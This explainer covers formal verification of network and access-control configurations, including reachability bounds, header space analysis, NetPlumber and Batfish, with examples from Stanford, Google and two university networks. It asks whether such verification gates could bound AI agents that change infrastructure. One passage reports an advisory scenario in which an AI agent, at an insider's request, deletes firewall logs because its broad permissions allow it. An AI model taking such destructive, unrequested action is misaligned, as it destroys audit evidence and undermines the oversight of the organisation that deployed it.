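# Formal verification of network and access-control configurations, and whether it can bound AI agents that change infrastructure

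## What does it mean to prove something about a configuration?

A network or access-control configuration is the set of settings that determine how routers, firewalls and cloud services treat traffic and requests. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish what those settings allow. A verifier builds a mathematical model of the behaviour that follows from the configuration and uses it to check, for example, whether anyone on the internet can reach a company's database. Unlike an ordinary test, this check covers every packet or request that the model can express. Large cloud providers run such tools today, and the tools may have a new use as more AI systems change infrastructure on their own.

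### A small network

An example company has an internet gateway, a web server, a database and a storage bucket (a cloud service's container for files). The gateway is a router, which reads the addresses in each incoming packet's header and sends the packet on through one of its connections. The company owns every address that begins with 203.0.113, including 203.0.113.10 for its web server and 203.0.113.20 for its database.

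The gateway's forwarding table has three lines. Packets for the web server's address go to the web server, packets for the database's address go to the database, and all others go out to the internet. The gateway forwards packets by destination alone, so it would deliver a packet to the database no matter who sent it. To prevent this, the company applies an access-control list (ACL), an ordered list of rules that permit or drop packets based on their header fields, to the connection that leads to the database. Its only rule, the firewall rule in this example, permits packets from 203.0.113.10 to 203.0.113.20 on port 5432, where the database listens. The gateway drops all other packets bound for that connection.

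Forwarding tables and filters make up the data plane, the part of a network that acts on packets. Someone could type this company's three lines by hand, but in larger networks the routers compute their tables by exchanging routes through routing protocols, which are the control plane. When a link fails, the control plane computes new tables, so one configuration can produce many data planes.

A cloud virtual network is a network that the provider's software emulates for one customer. Its gateway, table and filter are records that the customer edits through a programming interface, rather than separate devices. In this example, the bucket has an access policy instead of its own packet filter. An access policy is a document stating which principals (users, programs or services with an identity) may perform which actions on which resources, and under which conditions. The company's policy lets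 the web server's identity read the files, provided the connection is encrypted.

### One packet or all of them

Engineers usually check whether traffic gets through by sending probe packets with the standard tools, ping and traceroute, and recording what comes back. An engineer who probes the database from home and gets no answer knows only that this probe failed. A packet's IPv4 source and destination addresses are 32 bits each and its two port numbers are 16 bits each, so these fields alone allow 2^96 combinations, or about 8 × 10^28. Trying them all at a billion probes a second would take about 2.5 trillion years. In his lecture slides *Network Verification*, Varghese puts the number of possible headers at 2^100.

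According to lecture slides from Rutgers University, testing checks whether a network satisfies a property for a given message, while verification checks whether it does so for all messages.

The engineer's probe of the company's network fails, as it should, because its source address is not the web server's. But the sender of a packet fills in the source field, so an outsider can still write 203.0.113.10 there. Reasoning about sets of packets finds this hole even if nobody thinks to look for it. Any of the 2^96 possible headers can enter from the internet. The firewall rule fixes the source, destination and destination port but allows any source port, so 2^16, or 65,536, of those headers pass it. Each one is a counterexample, meaning a concrete packet or request that violates the property. If the gateway discards packets that arrive from the internet with one of the company's own addresses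 as their source, the set of headers that can enter no longer overlaps with the set that the firewall rule allows, which proves that no packet from the internet reaches the database.

A valid counterexample may not matter to engineers. For example, the sender of a packet with a spoofed source address never sees the reply. Brown, Fogel and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool*, report that engineers may find violations involving such packets uninteresting, and that a large number of them can hide real faults.

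Counting is hopeless for the bucket because a request contains strings such as user names and file names, but the same contrast applies. Amazon's labels for buckets are statements about all requests. According to All Things Distributed's *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning*, a post from inside Amazon's cloud division, "public" means that the policy allows some public request, and "not public" means that it denies every public request.

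### Why such proofs are feasible

For software in general, no automatic method can decide every question of this kind. Configurations are easier because each device applies a finite list of rules to a packet, and in the simplest networks those rules do not change as packets pass through. Netverify's *Current state of research*, an overview from a research blog, adds that even programmable data planes contain no loops or recursion, since a device has to forward packets as fast as they arrive. Misconfigured routers can still send a packet in circles, but a verifier can look for that fault.

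The other reason is that packets fall into large groups which the network treats alike. *Atomic Predicates for Network Verification*, by Hongkun Yang and Simon Lam of the University of Texas at Austin, defines these groups exactly. Two packets are equivalent if and only if every filter in the network passes both or drops both. A forwarding table counts as a filter here, because it passes a packet through one connection and not through the others. In the company's network, packets fall into three groups by destination (web server, database or elsewhere). Dividing each group by whether the source is inside or outside the company's range makes six, and the firewall rule splits one of the six in two. The 2^96 headers therefore form seven classes, and checking one member of each class checks them all. In the data centres that Varghese describes, 2^100 headers formed about 4,000 classes.

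The number is not guaranteed to be this small. In the worst case, the time to intersect two packet sets grows exponentially with the number of header bits, according to the University of Texas at Austin page. The methods work because people write rules in some order, by address block and service, and build large networks from repeated parts. *Scaling Network Verification using Symmetry and Surgery* (Plotkin, Bjørner and colleagues, 2016) exploits this repetition in data centres with about 100,000 machines and nearly a million routing rules.

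The assumption that rules don't change fails for some common equipment. A stateful firewall admits a packet from outside only if an earlier packet from inside caused it to allow that traffic, so its behaviour depends on the packets it has already handled. *New directions for network verification* criticises much of the earlier work for covering only fixed rules, and Netverify lists verifying stateful data planes as an unsolved problem.

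### What exactly the proof is about

A check runs on a snapshot, which is the full configuration at one moment, either actual or proposed. Because a proposed snapshot is just a set of files, a verifier can examine a change before anyone applies it. An invariant is a property that must hold in every snapshot.

An upper-bound property states what must never be allowed, such as "No internet traffic reaches the database." A lower-bound property states what must stay allowed, such as "The web server can reach the database." An operator needs both kinds, because disconnecting the gateway would satisfy the upper bound even if it also blocked traffic that should be allowed. For the bucket, the upper bound might be that no identity outside the company can read a file, and the lower bound that the web server can.

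The language of bounds goes back to *On Static Reachability Analysis of IP Networks* (Xie, Greenberg and colleagues, 2005), which defined reachability precisely as the set of packets that a network will carry from one point to another. The paper labels each link with the set of packets it can carry. A path can carry only the intersection of its links' sets, because a packet has to pass every link, and the packets that can get from one point to another are the union of the sets for all paths between them. Routes are handled the same way, since a route to a destination acts like a filter that permits packets for that destination. Computing reachability is then a standard graph problem with known algorithms, which are fast if each set operation counts as a single step.

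The tables change whenever a link fails or a neighbouring network announces a new route, so Xie and colleagues define two sets of packets for each pair of points. The upper bound contains every packet that can get through in at least one state of the tables, and the lower bound contains only those that get through in every state. A network stays within its ceiling if the upper bound contains no forbidden packet, and meets its floor if the lower bound contains every required one.

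The paper's worked example is a company with two sales offices and a central office that houses the database servers. Each sales office has a filter that lets its own accounting machines send database traffic and blocks it from everyone else. The operators plan to add backup links. Computing the bounds with and without these links reveals two mistakes. First, the backup fails for the first office's database traffic when that office loses its main link, because the traffic then has to pass the second office's filter, which drops it. Second, some of the multicast traffic (packets addressed to many receivers at once) that the second office's filter was meant to confine can now escape. Ping would find neither mistake unless someone shut down a main link, because the backup links carry no traffic until then. The network is invented, and the paper has no experiments.

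Computing either bound exactly would require a bug-for-bug copy of every router's software, and the team had counted more than 200 software versions in 31 real networks. So they settled for estimates that err on the safe side. An upper bound that is too large may raise a false alarm about the database, but it will still include every packet that can get in. This makes the check sound, meaning that it never reports a property as holding when the property fails in the model. For the lower bound, the safe estimate is one that is too small, and their proof that it is safe assumes that routing will use a path whenever it is the only one left.

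"In the model" is an important qualification. A sound check can still be wrong about the real network if the model misdescribes the devices.

Varghese writes the two planes as functions, which makes clear how much a given proof covers. The control plane takes a configuration c and an environment e (failed links, routes announced by neighbours) and returns a forwarding table. The data plane takes a forwarding table f and a header h and returns what happens to the packet. With Φ for the property, verifying the data plane means showing

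for every h: Φ(h, DataPlane(f, h))

for one fixed table. Verifying the control plane means showing

for every e and h: Φ(h, DataPlane(ControlPlane(c, e), h))

which is much harder, because the proof now has to cover every environment as well. A verdict of the simpler kind on the company's network is about the table as it stands. It may no longer apply after the next link failure.

### The machinery underneath

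Most verifiers hand the heavy work to one of a few general techniques.

An SMT solver decides whether a logical formula over strings, numbers and bit vectors is true for at least one set of values. The verifier gives the solver the negation of the property it is checking, for instance that a packet's source address is 203.0.113.10 and is outside the company's range. If no values satisfy the formula, the property holds. Otherwise, the values that satisfy it are a counterexample.

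Verifiers often represent sets of packets with a binary decision diagram (BDD), a compact graph for a yes-or-no function of many bits. Each node tests one header bit, and every path through the graph ends at "in the set" or "not in the set". *Network Verification Using Atomic Predicates* (Lam, 2017) gives an upper limit of 2 + 2h nodes for a single ACL rule of the usual form, where h is the number of header bits. For the 96 bits above, the limit is 194 nodes.

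Datalog is a language for writing rules that derive new facts from known ones. For example, one could state as facts which devices forward packets to which, and add the rule that if a packet reaches device A and A forwards it to device B, the packet also reaches B. The Datalog engine applies the rule until it can derive no new facts.

### From the 2005 paper to the cloud

The idea took some years to reach working networks. In *Debugging the Data Plane with Anteater* (2011), Mai, Khurshid and colleagues turned forwarding tables into formulas for a SAT solver, which is simpler than an SMT solver and handles only true-or-false variables. *Header Space Analysis* (Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown, 2012) instead computed how a network handles whole sets of headers, which gave all the violating packets rather than just one. A year later, *Real time Network Policy Checking Using Header Space Analysis*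 introduced NetPlumber, a tool that updates its results after each change instead of starting over. Batfish, introduced in *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis* (2015), derives the data plane from the configuration files, so it can find errors before deployment. According to All Things Distributed, Amazon was using Zelkova to analyse access policies and Tiros to analyse network paths by 2019. Google has re-implemented Yang and Lam's method for its virtual private clouds, according to the University of Texas at Austin.

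### Why AI agents raise the question

All these tools were developed around human operators and the programs they wrote. Some AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools, now act on infrastructure. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, lists permission to act on systems and operating environments as a key attribute of agents, and says agents are intended to run without continuous human intervention. In one of its scenarios, a company gives an agent broad write access to install security patches. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. The agencies advise organisations never to grant agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them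 only for low-risk tasks.

Imprivata (2026), which sells access-management software, warns that a poorly governed agent can make changes faster than teams can review them. This is a vendor's warning, not a measurement, but the problem predates AI agents. The NetPlumber paper, as reproduced in slides from Temple University, estimated that an enterprise network changes once or twice a day, while a shared data centre under program control might change thousands of times a second. People can't review thousands of changes a second, but a program could check each proposed snapshot before it takes effect, if it runs fast enough.

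## How does header space analysis find every packet that can get through?

Header space analysis answers a reachability question by passing sets of packets through a model of the network. It starts with every header a sender could write, follows that set through each box on the way to the destination, and records what each box drops or rewrites. The set that remains at the destination contains every packet that can arrive. Kazemian and colleagues wanted a method that would work for any protocol. Earlier tools, including the analysis by Xie and colleagues, dealt only with IP networks, while a switch or router in 2012 might handle ten or more packet formats at once.

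### Sets of headers

Header space analysis treats a header as a string of bits and ignores what the fields mean. If no header is longer than L bits, each header is a point in {0,1}^L, the space of all strings of L bits. The model leaves out the packet's contents because it assumes they do not affect forwarding. For a device that reads the contents, such as an intrusion detector, L would have to cover the whole packet.

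A wildcard expression describes a set of headers using L symbols, each 0, 1 or x, where x stands for either value. With 8-bit headers, 1001xxxx covers the 16 headers that begin with 1001. The example company's firewall rule is a single wildcard expression of 96 symbols, with an x for each of the 16 source port bits and a fixed bit everywhere else. Some sets need more than one expression, so the method represents a general set as a union of expressions. For example, no single expression covers exactly the headers in 1111xxxx and 0000xxxx.

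To intersect two expressions, one compares them symbol by symbol. An x gives way to whatever stands opposite it, and two equal bits stay as they are. A 0 opposite a 1 gives z, meaning that no value fits, and a single z makes the whole intersection empty. Two of the paper's examples are

11000xxx ∩ xx00010x = 1100010x

1100xxxx ∩ 111001xx = 11z001xx = ∅

Computers can intersect two sets very quickly. The software stores each symbol as two bits, the first for whether the symbol can be 1 and the second for whether it can be 0 (Farrow and Kazemian, 2024, *NSDI'24 Test-of-Time Award*). A 1 becomes 10, a 0 becomes 01, x becomes 11 and z becomes 00. The intersection then takes one AND operation on the stored bits.

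Subtraction needs the complement. A header lies outside 100xxxxx if it differs in at least one of the three fixed bits, so the complement is 0xxxxxxx ∪ x1xxxxxx ∪ xx1xxxxx. To subtract B from A, one intersects A with the complement of B. In the paper's example,

100xxxxx − 10011xxx = 1000xxxx ∪ 100x0xxx

because a header that begins with 100 can escape the second set only through its fourth or fifth bit. If A − B is empty, every header in A is also in B. That is the test for an upper-bound property, with A as the headers that arrive and B as the headers that may.

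### Boxes as functions

Each box becomes a transfer function T. It takes a header h that arrives at port p (here a connection on the box, not a port number in the header) and gives the set of headers and ports that come out:

T(h, p) = {(h1, p1), (h2, p2), …}

An empty set means the box drops the packet. Several pairs can mean the box sends copies to several places, or that it picks one exit in a way the model cannot predict, as a load balancer does. A firewall compares the header with an ordered list of wildcard expressions. An address translator, which typically lets many machines share a few public addresses, overwrites some header bits.

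The rules inside these functions come from the configuration and the current tables. As Kazemian explained to Farrow, an ACL line that permits traffic from one address to another becomes a rule that matches those address bits and passes the packet to the next function in the same device. A route becomes a rule that matches a block of destinations, writes the next device's hardware address into the packet and sends it out a particular port.

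A second kind of function, Γ, describes the cabling. It takes a header at one end of a link and delivers it unchanged at the other end. Following a packet means applying T and Γ in turn. Since T gives a set, the next function has to apply to every member of that set, a step that the course slides *Lecture 12* (2022) call lifting. The reachability from a to b is then the union, over all paths between them, of the composed functions:

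R(a→b) = ⋃ Tn(Γ(Tn−1(… Γ(T1(h, p)) …)))

### A network worked by hand

In the paper's small example, five boxes are between sender a and receiver b, and headers are 8 bits long. The sender can put any value in the header, so the set of possible headers starts as xxxxxxxx.

| Box | Effect | Headers that leave it on the way to b |
|---|---|---|
| A, a router | forwards two blocks of headers | 1001xxxx ∪ 0011xxxx |
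| B, a firewall | drops headers that do not end in 10 | 1001xx10 ∪ 0011xx10 |
| C, a router | splits the traffic | 10011x10 to D, 10010x10 straight to E |
| D, an address translator | replaces the leading 100 with 010 | 01011x10 |
| E, a switch | forwards both sets to b | 01011x10 ∪ 10010x10 |

Headers that begin with 0011 pass the firewall, but C doesn't send them along either route to b. D rewrites a header h as (h AND 00011111) OR 01000000. The AND clears the first three bits, and the OR sets them to 010.

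So b can receive four of the 256 possible headers, two of which were rewritten after leaving a. The method composes functions to account for such rewrites. If no box rewrites anything, intersecting the sets along a path is enough. On the path through D, however, intersection would give the empty set, because 10011x10 and 01011x10 differ in their first bit, and the check would wrongly report that no packet can get through.

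To find which headers a must send, the analysis works backwards, using the inverse of each transfer function to get the inputs that could have produced a given output. D keeps the last five bits and accepts only headers that begin with 100 from C's side, so 01011x10 must have entered as 10011x10. The other boxes don't change the headers. So a can send 10011x10 ∪ 10010x10, which simplifies to 1001xx10. If the operator requires that a must not reach b, these four headers are all the counterexamples.

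### Loops and shared networks

The same method finds packets that loop through the network. The tool injects the all-x header at a port and follows it until it leaves the network or returns to a port it has already visited. It reports a loop only if that port is the one where the header started. The tool repeats the test from every port, so it finds a loop that begins further along when it starts from a port in that loop.

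Some loops end by themselves, for instance because a box rewrites the header on the way round. To tell these from infinite loops, the tool compares the set of packets that returns with the original set that produced it, which it finds by tracing backwards. If the two sets don't overlap, no packet goes round a second time. If the returning set lies wholly inside the original, the packets circle forever. Otherwise the tool keeps the overlap and repeats the comparison. It has to do this for ordinary IP packets because each router lowers a counter in the header, called the time to live, and drops the packet when the counter reaches zero. The overlap therefore shrinks with every round until it is empty.

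The team first wanted to study isolation on shared networks, such as one where two health-care providers use the same equipment but must not see each other's patient data. Each tenant gets a slice, which is a set of headers at each port. The first check is whether two slices are separate, meaning that their sets do not intersect at any port. Traffic can still leak between separate slices if a box rewrites a header from one slice into a header that belongs to the other. The second check therefore applies a slice's transfer function to all of its headers and looks for results that fall inside another slice.

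Both checks take time proportional to the number of slices and to the square of the number of wildcard expressions per slice. With 500 random slices on a model of Stanford University's network, checking a new slice of 50 expressions for overlap took 4.7 seconds, and checking a new rewrite rule for leaks took 0.26 seconds. At 1,000 expressions per slice, the overlap check took almost half an hour, but Stanford's existing divisions all needed fewer than ten expressions.

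### What the computation costs

Sending every possible L-bit header through the model would take O(2^L) time. Header space analysis avoids this by sending sets of headers through together, as long as the sets don't split into too many pieces. A table of rules can split a set into one piece for each rule it matches, so a set described by R1 expressions can become up to R1 × R2 pieces after passing through R2 rules. If that happened at every hop, the number of pieces would grow exponentially.

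Kazemian and colleagues assume linear fragmentation, meaning that R expressions entering a table of R rules come out as at most cR expressions, where c is a constant much smaller than R. Each hop then takes about R² comparisons, and a reachability test takes O(dR²) time, where d is the largest number of hops on any route. Loop detection from P ports takes O(dPR²) time.

The assumption holds only if each expression matches just a few rules in each table. The team argues that this is likely because networks exist to connect things. Rules become less specific towards the core, where one line may cover a whole campus, so most sets pass through whole and mainly the filters split them. This is an observation about how people build networks, and it fails when one box forwards by destination and another filters by source, because D destinations and S sources can produce D × S pieces. The team's software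 eases that case by applying one of the two sets of rules last.

Later work gives the assumption some support. *Efficient Loop Detection in Forwarding Networks and Representing Atoms in a Field* (2018) introduces a measure of how much forwarding rules overlap and shows that the number of header classes grows only polynomially if this measure stays below a constant. The measure appears to be very low in practice. But earlier methods of loop detection can take exponential time even in simple cases with few classes, according to the same paper.

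### The Stanford test

The team's software, Hassel, builds the transfer functions from the output of five standard commands on Cisco routers. They ran it on Stanford's backbone, which joins 14 routers for departments and dormitories to two backbone routers through ten switches. The network had more than 757,000 forwarding entries and 1,500 ACL rules. On a laptop, building the model took 151 seconds, loop detection from 30 ports took 560 seconds, and a reachability test took 13 seconds on average.

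Four routers held 733,000 entries, one for each internet subnet in their tables. These all pointed to the same exit, so compression could cut the total number of entries to about 4,200. Without compression, the loop test would have taken 19 times as long. Postponing subtraction sped up the tests even more. Where a specific rule takes priority over a general one, the software stores "the general set minus the specific set" and expands it into separate pieces only when it has to. Switching this off made the tests more than 400 times slower.

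Later that year, Kazemian and colleagues presented a version in C that cut the loop test to about 5 seconds and the reachability test to 40 milliseconds. The public code, *hassel public*, includes the Stanford data, so others can repeat the analysis.

Hassel found loops that would be infinite without the time-to-live counter for packets to 10 addresses, and loops of a single round for packets to 16 subnets. (The number of paths involved is 16 in the paper's text but 14 in a caption.) The infinite loops came from how people had joined Stanford's virtual local networks, which are separate logical networks on the same switches. Each one broadcasts along a spanning tree, a set of links that contains no loop. But a packet broadcast on one virtual network could reach a router that forwarded it to a second, whose broadcast carried it to another router that sent it back to the first.

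These were mostly latent faults. Switches normally remember which connection leads to which machine, so they don't need to broadcast. The team deliberately left the remembered entries out of the model to expose problems that would appear once those entries expired.

They also introduced a plausible typing error. Stanford owns the address block 171.64.0.0/14, and a rule on its backbone routers drops packets for unused addresses in that block. If someone types /16 by mistake, the rule covers only a quarter of the block. Packets for unused addresses in the rest go out to the internet provider, which may send them back, creating a loop. Hassel found the loop in under ten minutes and traced it to the forwarding rule responsible.

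### Rechecking only what changed

Most changes touch only a few rules, so NetPlumber, the tool from *Real time Network Policy Checking Using Header Space Analysis*, stores its intermediate results and reuses them. It is best suited to software-defined networks, where a central program called the controller writes the rules for all the switches. NetPlumber sits between the controller and the switches, checks each new or deleted rule, and can alert an operator or block the change. When it blocks changes, it is a verification gate, a step that applies a proposed change only if the resulting snapshot passes the checks.

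NetPlumber keeps a graph with one node for each rule. A pipe joins two rules if a link connects their boxes and the second rule matches some header that the first can output. The tool starts by sending the all-x header from each source through the pipes and storing the set that reaches each rule. Probes in the graph check the properties. A universal probe reports a violation if any arriving set breaks its condition, which suits upper-bound properties. An existential probe passes if at least one arriving set meets its condition, which is a weak lower bound because a single permitted packet is enough.

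The paper's example has four switches and 8-bit headers. Suppose only packets ending in 010 may leave the network at the far side. The first switch has a high-priority rule that sends 1010xxxx packets to switch 2. Its lowest-priority rule sends the remaining 10xxxxxx packets to switch 3, which forwards those that begin with 101. Switch 4, the exit, accepts only 1010xxxx packets from switch 3 and only packets ending in 010 from switch 2. No packet gets out through switch 3, because the first switch has already sent all the 1010xxxx packets to switch 2.

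Now someone deletes the high-priority rule. NetPlumber removes the sets that passed through it and returns 1010xxxx to the lowest-priority rule. It then pushes this set through switches 3 and 4 to the exit, where the probe finds headers that don't end in 010. The deletion has opened a path elsewhere, and NetPlumber has found it without recomputing the rest of the network. Adding one rule takes O(r + spd) time, where r is the number of entries per table, s the number of sources, p the number of pipes attached to the rule and d the number of hops. Farrow and Kazemian say that NetPlumber uses more memory to save time.

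The team measured updates on three real networks. With a single source, the averages were:

| Network | Forwarding rules | One added rule | One added link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's network between data centres | 143,000 | 0.28 ms | 1.5 s |
| Stanford backbone | 757,000 | 0.20 ms | 3.0 s |
| Internet2, a US national backbone | 100,000 | 0.53 ms | 4.8 s |

Links take thousands of times longer because one link can create a great many pipes.

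Checking a realistic set of properties requires more sources. On Google's network, the team checked that each of 52 data-centre switches could reach all the others, which makes more than 2,600 pairs. The median update took 0.77 milliseconds. The average was 5.74 milliseconds because a few default rules, on which many others depend, took about a second each. That average allows about 170 changes a second, far more than an enterprise needs but fewer than the thousands a second that the team expects in shared data centres. Splitting the graph into five parts reduced the average to 1.39 milliseconds, in a simulation that ran the parts one after another and counted only the slowest part's time.

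The updates in the Google test were the differences between two snapshots taken six weeks apart. The team did not know the order in which the updates had been made, so it tried two orders. When the team added all the new rules before deleting the old ones, every pair stayed connected throughout. When the team deleted the old rules first, NetPlumber reported violations along the way, so a gate that blocks each violating step would have stopped the update even though its final state was correct. The paper suggests switching the probes off during such a sequence, but that leaves the states in between unchecked.

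Later tools mostly keep the incremental approach but change how they store the sets. VeriFlow, which appeared at the same conference as NetPlumber, groups equivalent packets into classes and ran about as fast, but it could not handle arbitrary header rewriting. Several successors also use classes of equivalent packets, according to *A Precise and Expressive Lattice-theoretical Framework for Efficient Network Verification* (2019), and Batfish now uses BDDs instead of wildcard expressions. *VERCEL* (2024) notes that the work of transforming header sets grows with the square of the number of headers, a problem such designs try to avoid.

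### What the check leaves out

Kazemian and colleagues compare their method to the checks that chip designers run on a finished layout. It examines the rules installed in the devices and has no information about what the designer wanted. Loops can be treated as errors anyway, because hardly anyone wants them, but reachability results have to be compared with the intended restrictions. For the test between Stanford's dormitories and its computer science department, the team took those restrictions from an administrator's comments in the configuration file. All of them held, but the test would not have covered a restriction that nobody had written down.

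Header space analysis does not show whether routing is efficient unless someone defines efficiency as a property to check. Stanford's administrators wanted no path between edge ports to exceed three hops. After the team gave NetPlumber that rule, it found a dozen routes that took four. The analysis can identify the line that causes a fault, but it does not explain how the line got there or what the device will do with the next routing message it receives.

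Hassel works on periodic snapshots, so it misses any problem that appears and disappears between two of them. NetPlumber catches most of these problems when a controller reports each change. In a conventional network the devices have to report changes themselves, and Brad Karp warns in his public summary of *Real time Network Policy Checking Using Header Space Analysis* that this could be a significant burden for a router that processes many updates a second. Karp adds that a link that repeatedly goes up and down because of a poor electrical connection might overload the checker, since each of those events takes seconds to verify.

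## How does Batfish check a routing change before it is deployed?

Batfish reads the configuration files of all the routers in a network, computes the forwarding tables those files would produce, and checks the tables before anyone applies the files. Header space analysis needs tables that already exist, so it can't check a change to the routing protocols until the routers have applied it and exchanged routes. By then, a mistake is already affecting traffic.

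In 2015, the tools that could run before deployment searched the configuration text for known mistakes, such as a routing session set up at only one end. According to *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*, they could not show whether a mistake affected forwarding. Tools that analysed live tables, such as Anteater and Hassel, could show the effect but left the operator to find the configuration lines that caused it.

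### A fault that spans two files

The same paper illustrates the problem using a small network based on a real university's configuration. Routers inside one organisation often run OSPF, a protocol in which every link has a cost and each router picks the path with the lowest total cost. Separate organisations exchange routes through BGP, in which each router filters and ranks the routes it receives according to local policy.

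The network's routers include n1, n2 and n3, and n2 connects to a private block of addresses. The operators want to let a customer attached to n1 and n2 reach this block but keep out the internet provider attached to n3, so they give n3 a route that drops and logs all packets for the block. But n2 and n3 both announce their local routes to the other routers with a metric of 10. Router n1 now has two equally good routes to the private block and, by default, splits its traffic between them. Only the packets it sends to n2 reach the block, because n3 drops the rest.

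Users might hardly notice. Routers usually keep all the packets of one connection on the same path, so a connection that fails will probably work on a later attempt, when a different source port puts it on the other path. A filter on n2 also omits one of the customer's two address blocks, but nobody would notice this second fault until n1 or its link to the customer failed, because traffic for that block still reaches the customer through n1.

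### From files to a verdict

Batfish works in four stages. The first, parsing, translates each vendor's configuration language into a common representation. The original version wrote everything as Datalog facts. For example, the line that gives n1's link to n2 an OSPF cost of 1 became OspfCost(n1, int1_2, 1).

The second stage computes the data plane from the parsed configuration and an environment (link states and neighbours' route announcements). Datalog rules describe what routers do with this information. One rule sets the cost of a route through a neighbour to the neighbour's own cost plus the cost of the link. If a router learns several routes to the same addresses, it takes the best one from each protocol, keeps those from the protocol with the highest configured rank, and installs the one with the lowest cost. An installed route can pass into another protocol and change which routes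 other routers choose, so the engine has to apply the rules repeatedly.

The third stage checks whether the network satisfies a property. In the example, the network must never both deliver and drop the same packet, and the solver found a packet from n1 to the private block that violates this property.

In the fourth stage, Batfish sends this counterexample through its model and records every route and ACL line that applies to the packet. The trace shows that n2 accepts the packet and n3 discards it. It also shows n1's two routes of cost 10 and the drop rule at the end of one of them. The operator can fix the network by raising the cost that n3 announces.

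### Two university networks

The team tested Batfish on the networks of two large universities, Net1 and Net2, in which the operators knew of no faults. Net1 had 21 routers and served 52 departments and other units, each treated as a separate customer network. Net2 had 17 routers connecting a main campus with its satellites.

Instead of asking the operators to write down everything they intended, the team devised three checks that need little or no input. Let accepted(e, h, s) mean that in environment e, at least one path delivers a packet with header h that starts at s, and let dropped(e, h, s) mean that at least one path drops it. Multipath consistency requires

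for every h and s: accepted(e, h, s) ⇒ not dropped(e, h, s)

so a packet's fate must not depend on which of several equal paths it takes. Failure consistency compares e with an environment e′ in which something has failed:

for every h and s: accepted(e, h, s) ⇒ accepted(e′, h, s)

The second check excludes packets addressed to the failed connection itself. The third check, destination consistency, looks for customers that can receive each other's traffic. If the operator disconnects a customer, no other part of the network should accept the packets that used to go to that customer.

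| Network and check | Violations | Confirmed as undesirable | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net1, multipath | 32 | 32 | 21 |
| Net1, failure | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Net1, destination | 55 | 55 | 1 |
| Net2, multipath | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Net2, failure | 77 | 18 | 0 |

The operators confirmed 119 of the 191 violations as undesirable and fixed 33. Many violations had similar causes, and the team sorted all 191 into 46 kinds.

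The most serious fault was a typo in the name of a filter list. The filter should have limited which routes one department could announce, but a Cisco router lets every announcement through if the list it refers to does not exist. The department could therefore have diverted some of the traffic meant for other departments or the internet. Elsewhere on Net1, the dormitories could have taken over an academic department's traffic. The operators fixed both faults.

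The failure check produced far more results that nobody wanted to act on. Some parts of the networks had no backup because a second line cost too much, and operators had deliberately configured some backup links to block certain traffic. A few results came from a wrong assumption in Batfish's model of virtual local networks. Operators also left some confirmed faults in place because the repair needed new hardware or they did not want to disturb a working system.

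Computing Net1's data plane took 238 minutes, and the failure check needed a separate data plane for each of 199 possible failures. The team advised operators with modest hardware to run the multipath check before a change and the failure check in the background after it.

### Why the developers dropped Datalog

Datalog let the team describe what routers do without programming each step, but it became a handicap as Batfish moved to larger networks. Brown and colleagues report that some router features were hard or impossible to express in Datalog. For example, a BGP filter can search for a pattern in the list of networks that a route has crossed. The 2015 version supported only patterns covering at most two consecutive networks, which was enough for the two universities.

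The developers also could not control the order in which the Datalog engine applied its rules. BGP's choices often depend on OSPF's costs, so it makes sense to finish OSPF first. The engine might instead compute BGP routes from provisional OSPF costs, then redo them when those costs changed. It also kept every rejected route in memory.

In some networks the computation never finished. Suppose two border routers each prefer to send traffic out through the other, and both learn an outside route to the same addresses. If the simulation updates both at once, each router announces its own route, switches to the other's, and withdraws its own because it no longer uses it. The routes they switched to are now gone, so both routers return to their own and the cycle repeats. Real routers are unlikely to keep updating at the same moment, so one announces first and the network settles.

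The developers rewrote the simulation in Java, and the new version computes OSPF before BGP. It divides the routers into groups so that no two neighbours exchange routes at the same moment, and it records the order in which routes arrive because real routers use that order to break ties. It still reports networks whose routing never settles. But for the two border routers, the live network can settle in either of two states, depending on which router receives the outside route first. Batfish computes only one of these states, so its verdict may not apply to the one the real network reaches.

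The Java code also handles a circular dependence that would have been awkward in Datalog. A BGP session is a connection across the network, so an ACL can block it and prevent some routes from arriving. Batfish rechecks the sessions at key points using the tables it has computed so far.

### Moving sets of packets along a graph

The solver-based verification was also too slow for large networks, and in early 2018 a new engine based on BDDs replaced it. Like header space analysis, the new engine pushes sets of packets through a model of the network. The model is a graph whose nodes are the steps a packet goes through, such as a table lookup or an ACL. Each edge is labeled with the set of packets that can move along it.

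In an example adapted from Brown and colleagues, routers R1, R2 and R3 each deliver packets for one block of addresses, P1, P2 and P3 respectively. R1 has two equally good routes to P3, one through R2 and one over a direct link to R3. An ACL on the direct link permits only SSH (the remote login protocol, on TCP port 22). The operator wants to know which TCP packets can enter at R1 and leave at R3.

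At first, the entrance to R1 holds the set of all TCP packets, and every other node holds the empty set. In each round, the engine intersects each node's set with the label on each outgoing edge and adds the result to the next node's set.

| Round | What the nodes receive |
|---|---|
| 1 | R1's table: all TCP packets |
| 2 | R1's exit: TCP to P1. R2's table: TCP to P2 or P3. The ACL: TCP to P3 |
| 3 | R2's exit: TCP to P2. R3's table: TCP to P3 from R2, and SSH to P3 from the ACL |
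| 4 | R3's exit: TCP to P3 |
| 5 | Nothing new, so the computation stops |

All TCP packets for P3 can therefore leave at R3. But the ACL drops those that take the direct link and are not SSH, so the network delivers non-SSH packets on one path and drops them on the other. This is a multipath violation, which the engine can find in the same graph by comparing the delivered packets with the dropped ones.

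The engine represents each set in this computation as a BDD. It keeps BDDs small by merging identical parts and removing any test that doesn't affect the result. For a fixed order of the header bits, every set has exactly one BDD, so the engine can easily check whether a set has changed since the last round. Batfish puts the destination address first and the source address second, because routers test these fields most often.

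The number of variables barely grows with the network because a BDD only has to describe a packet's header, which stays the same size. The node that holds the BDD shows where the packet is. In 11 real networks with between 75 and 2,735 devices, Brown and colleagues needed 261 variables for the header and at most 6 more for facts it doesn't contain, such as which zone (group of connections) a packet came from when it entered a firewall. The engine clears this information when the packet leaves the firewall, so all firewalls can share the same variables.

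A BDD with few variables can still be enormous if the set it represents follows no pattern. The method therefore relies on the sets in real networks being regular. Brown and colleagues found that even firewalls and address translators usually have compact BDDs.

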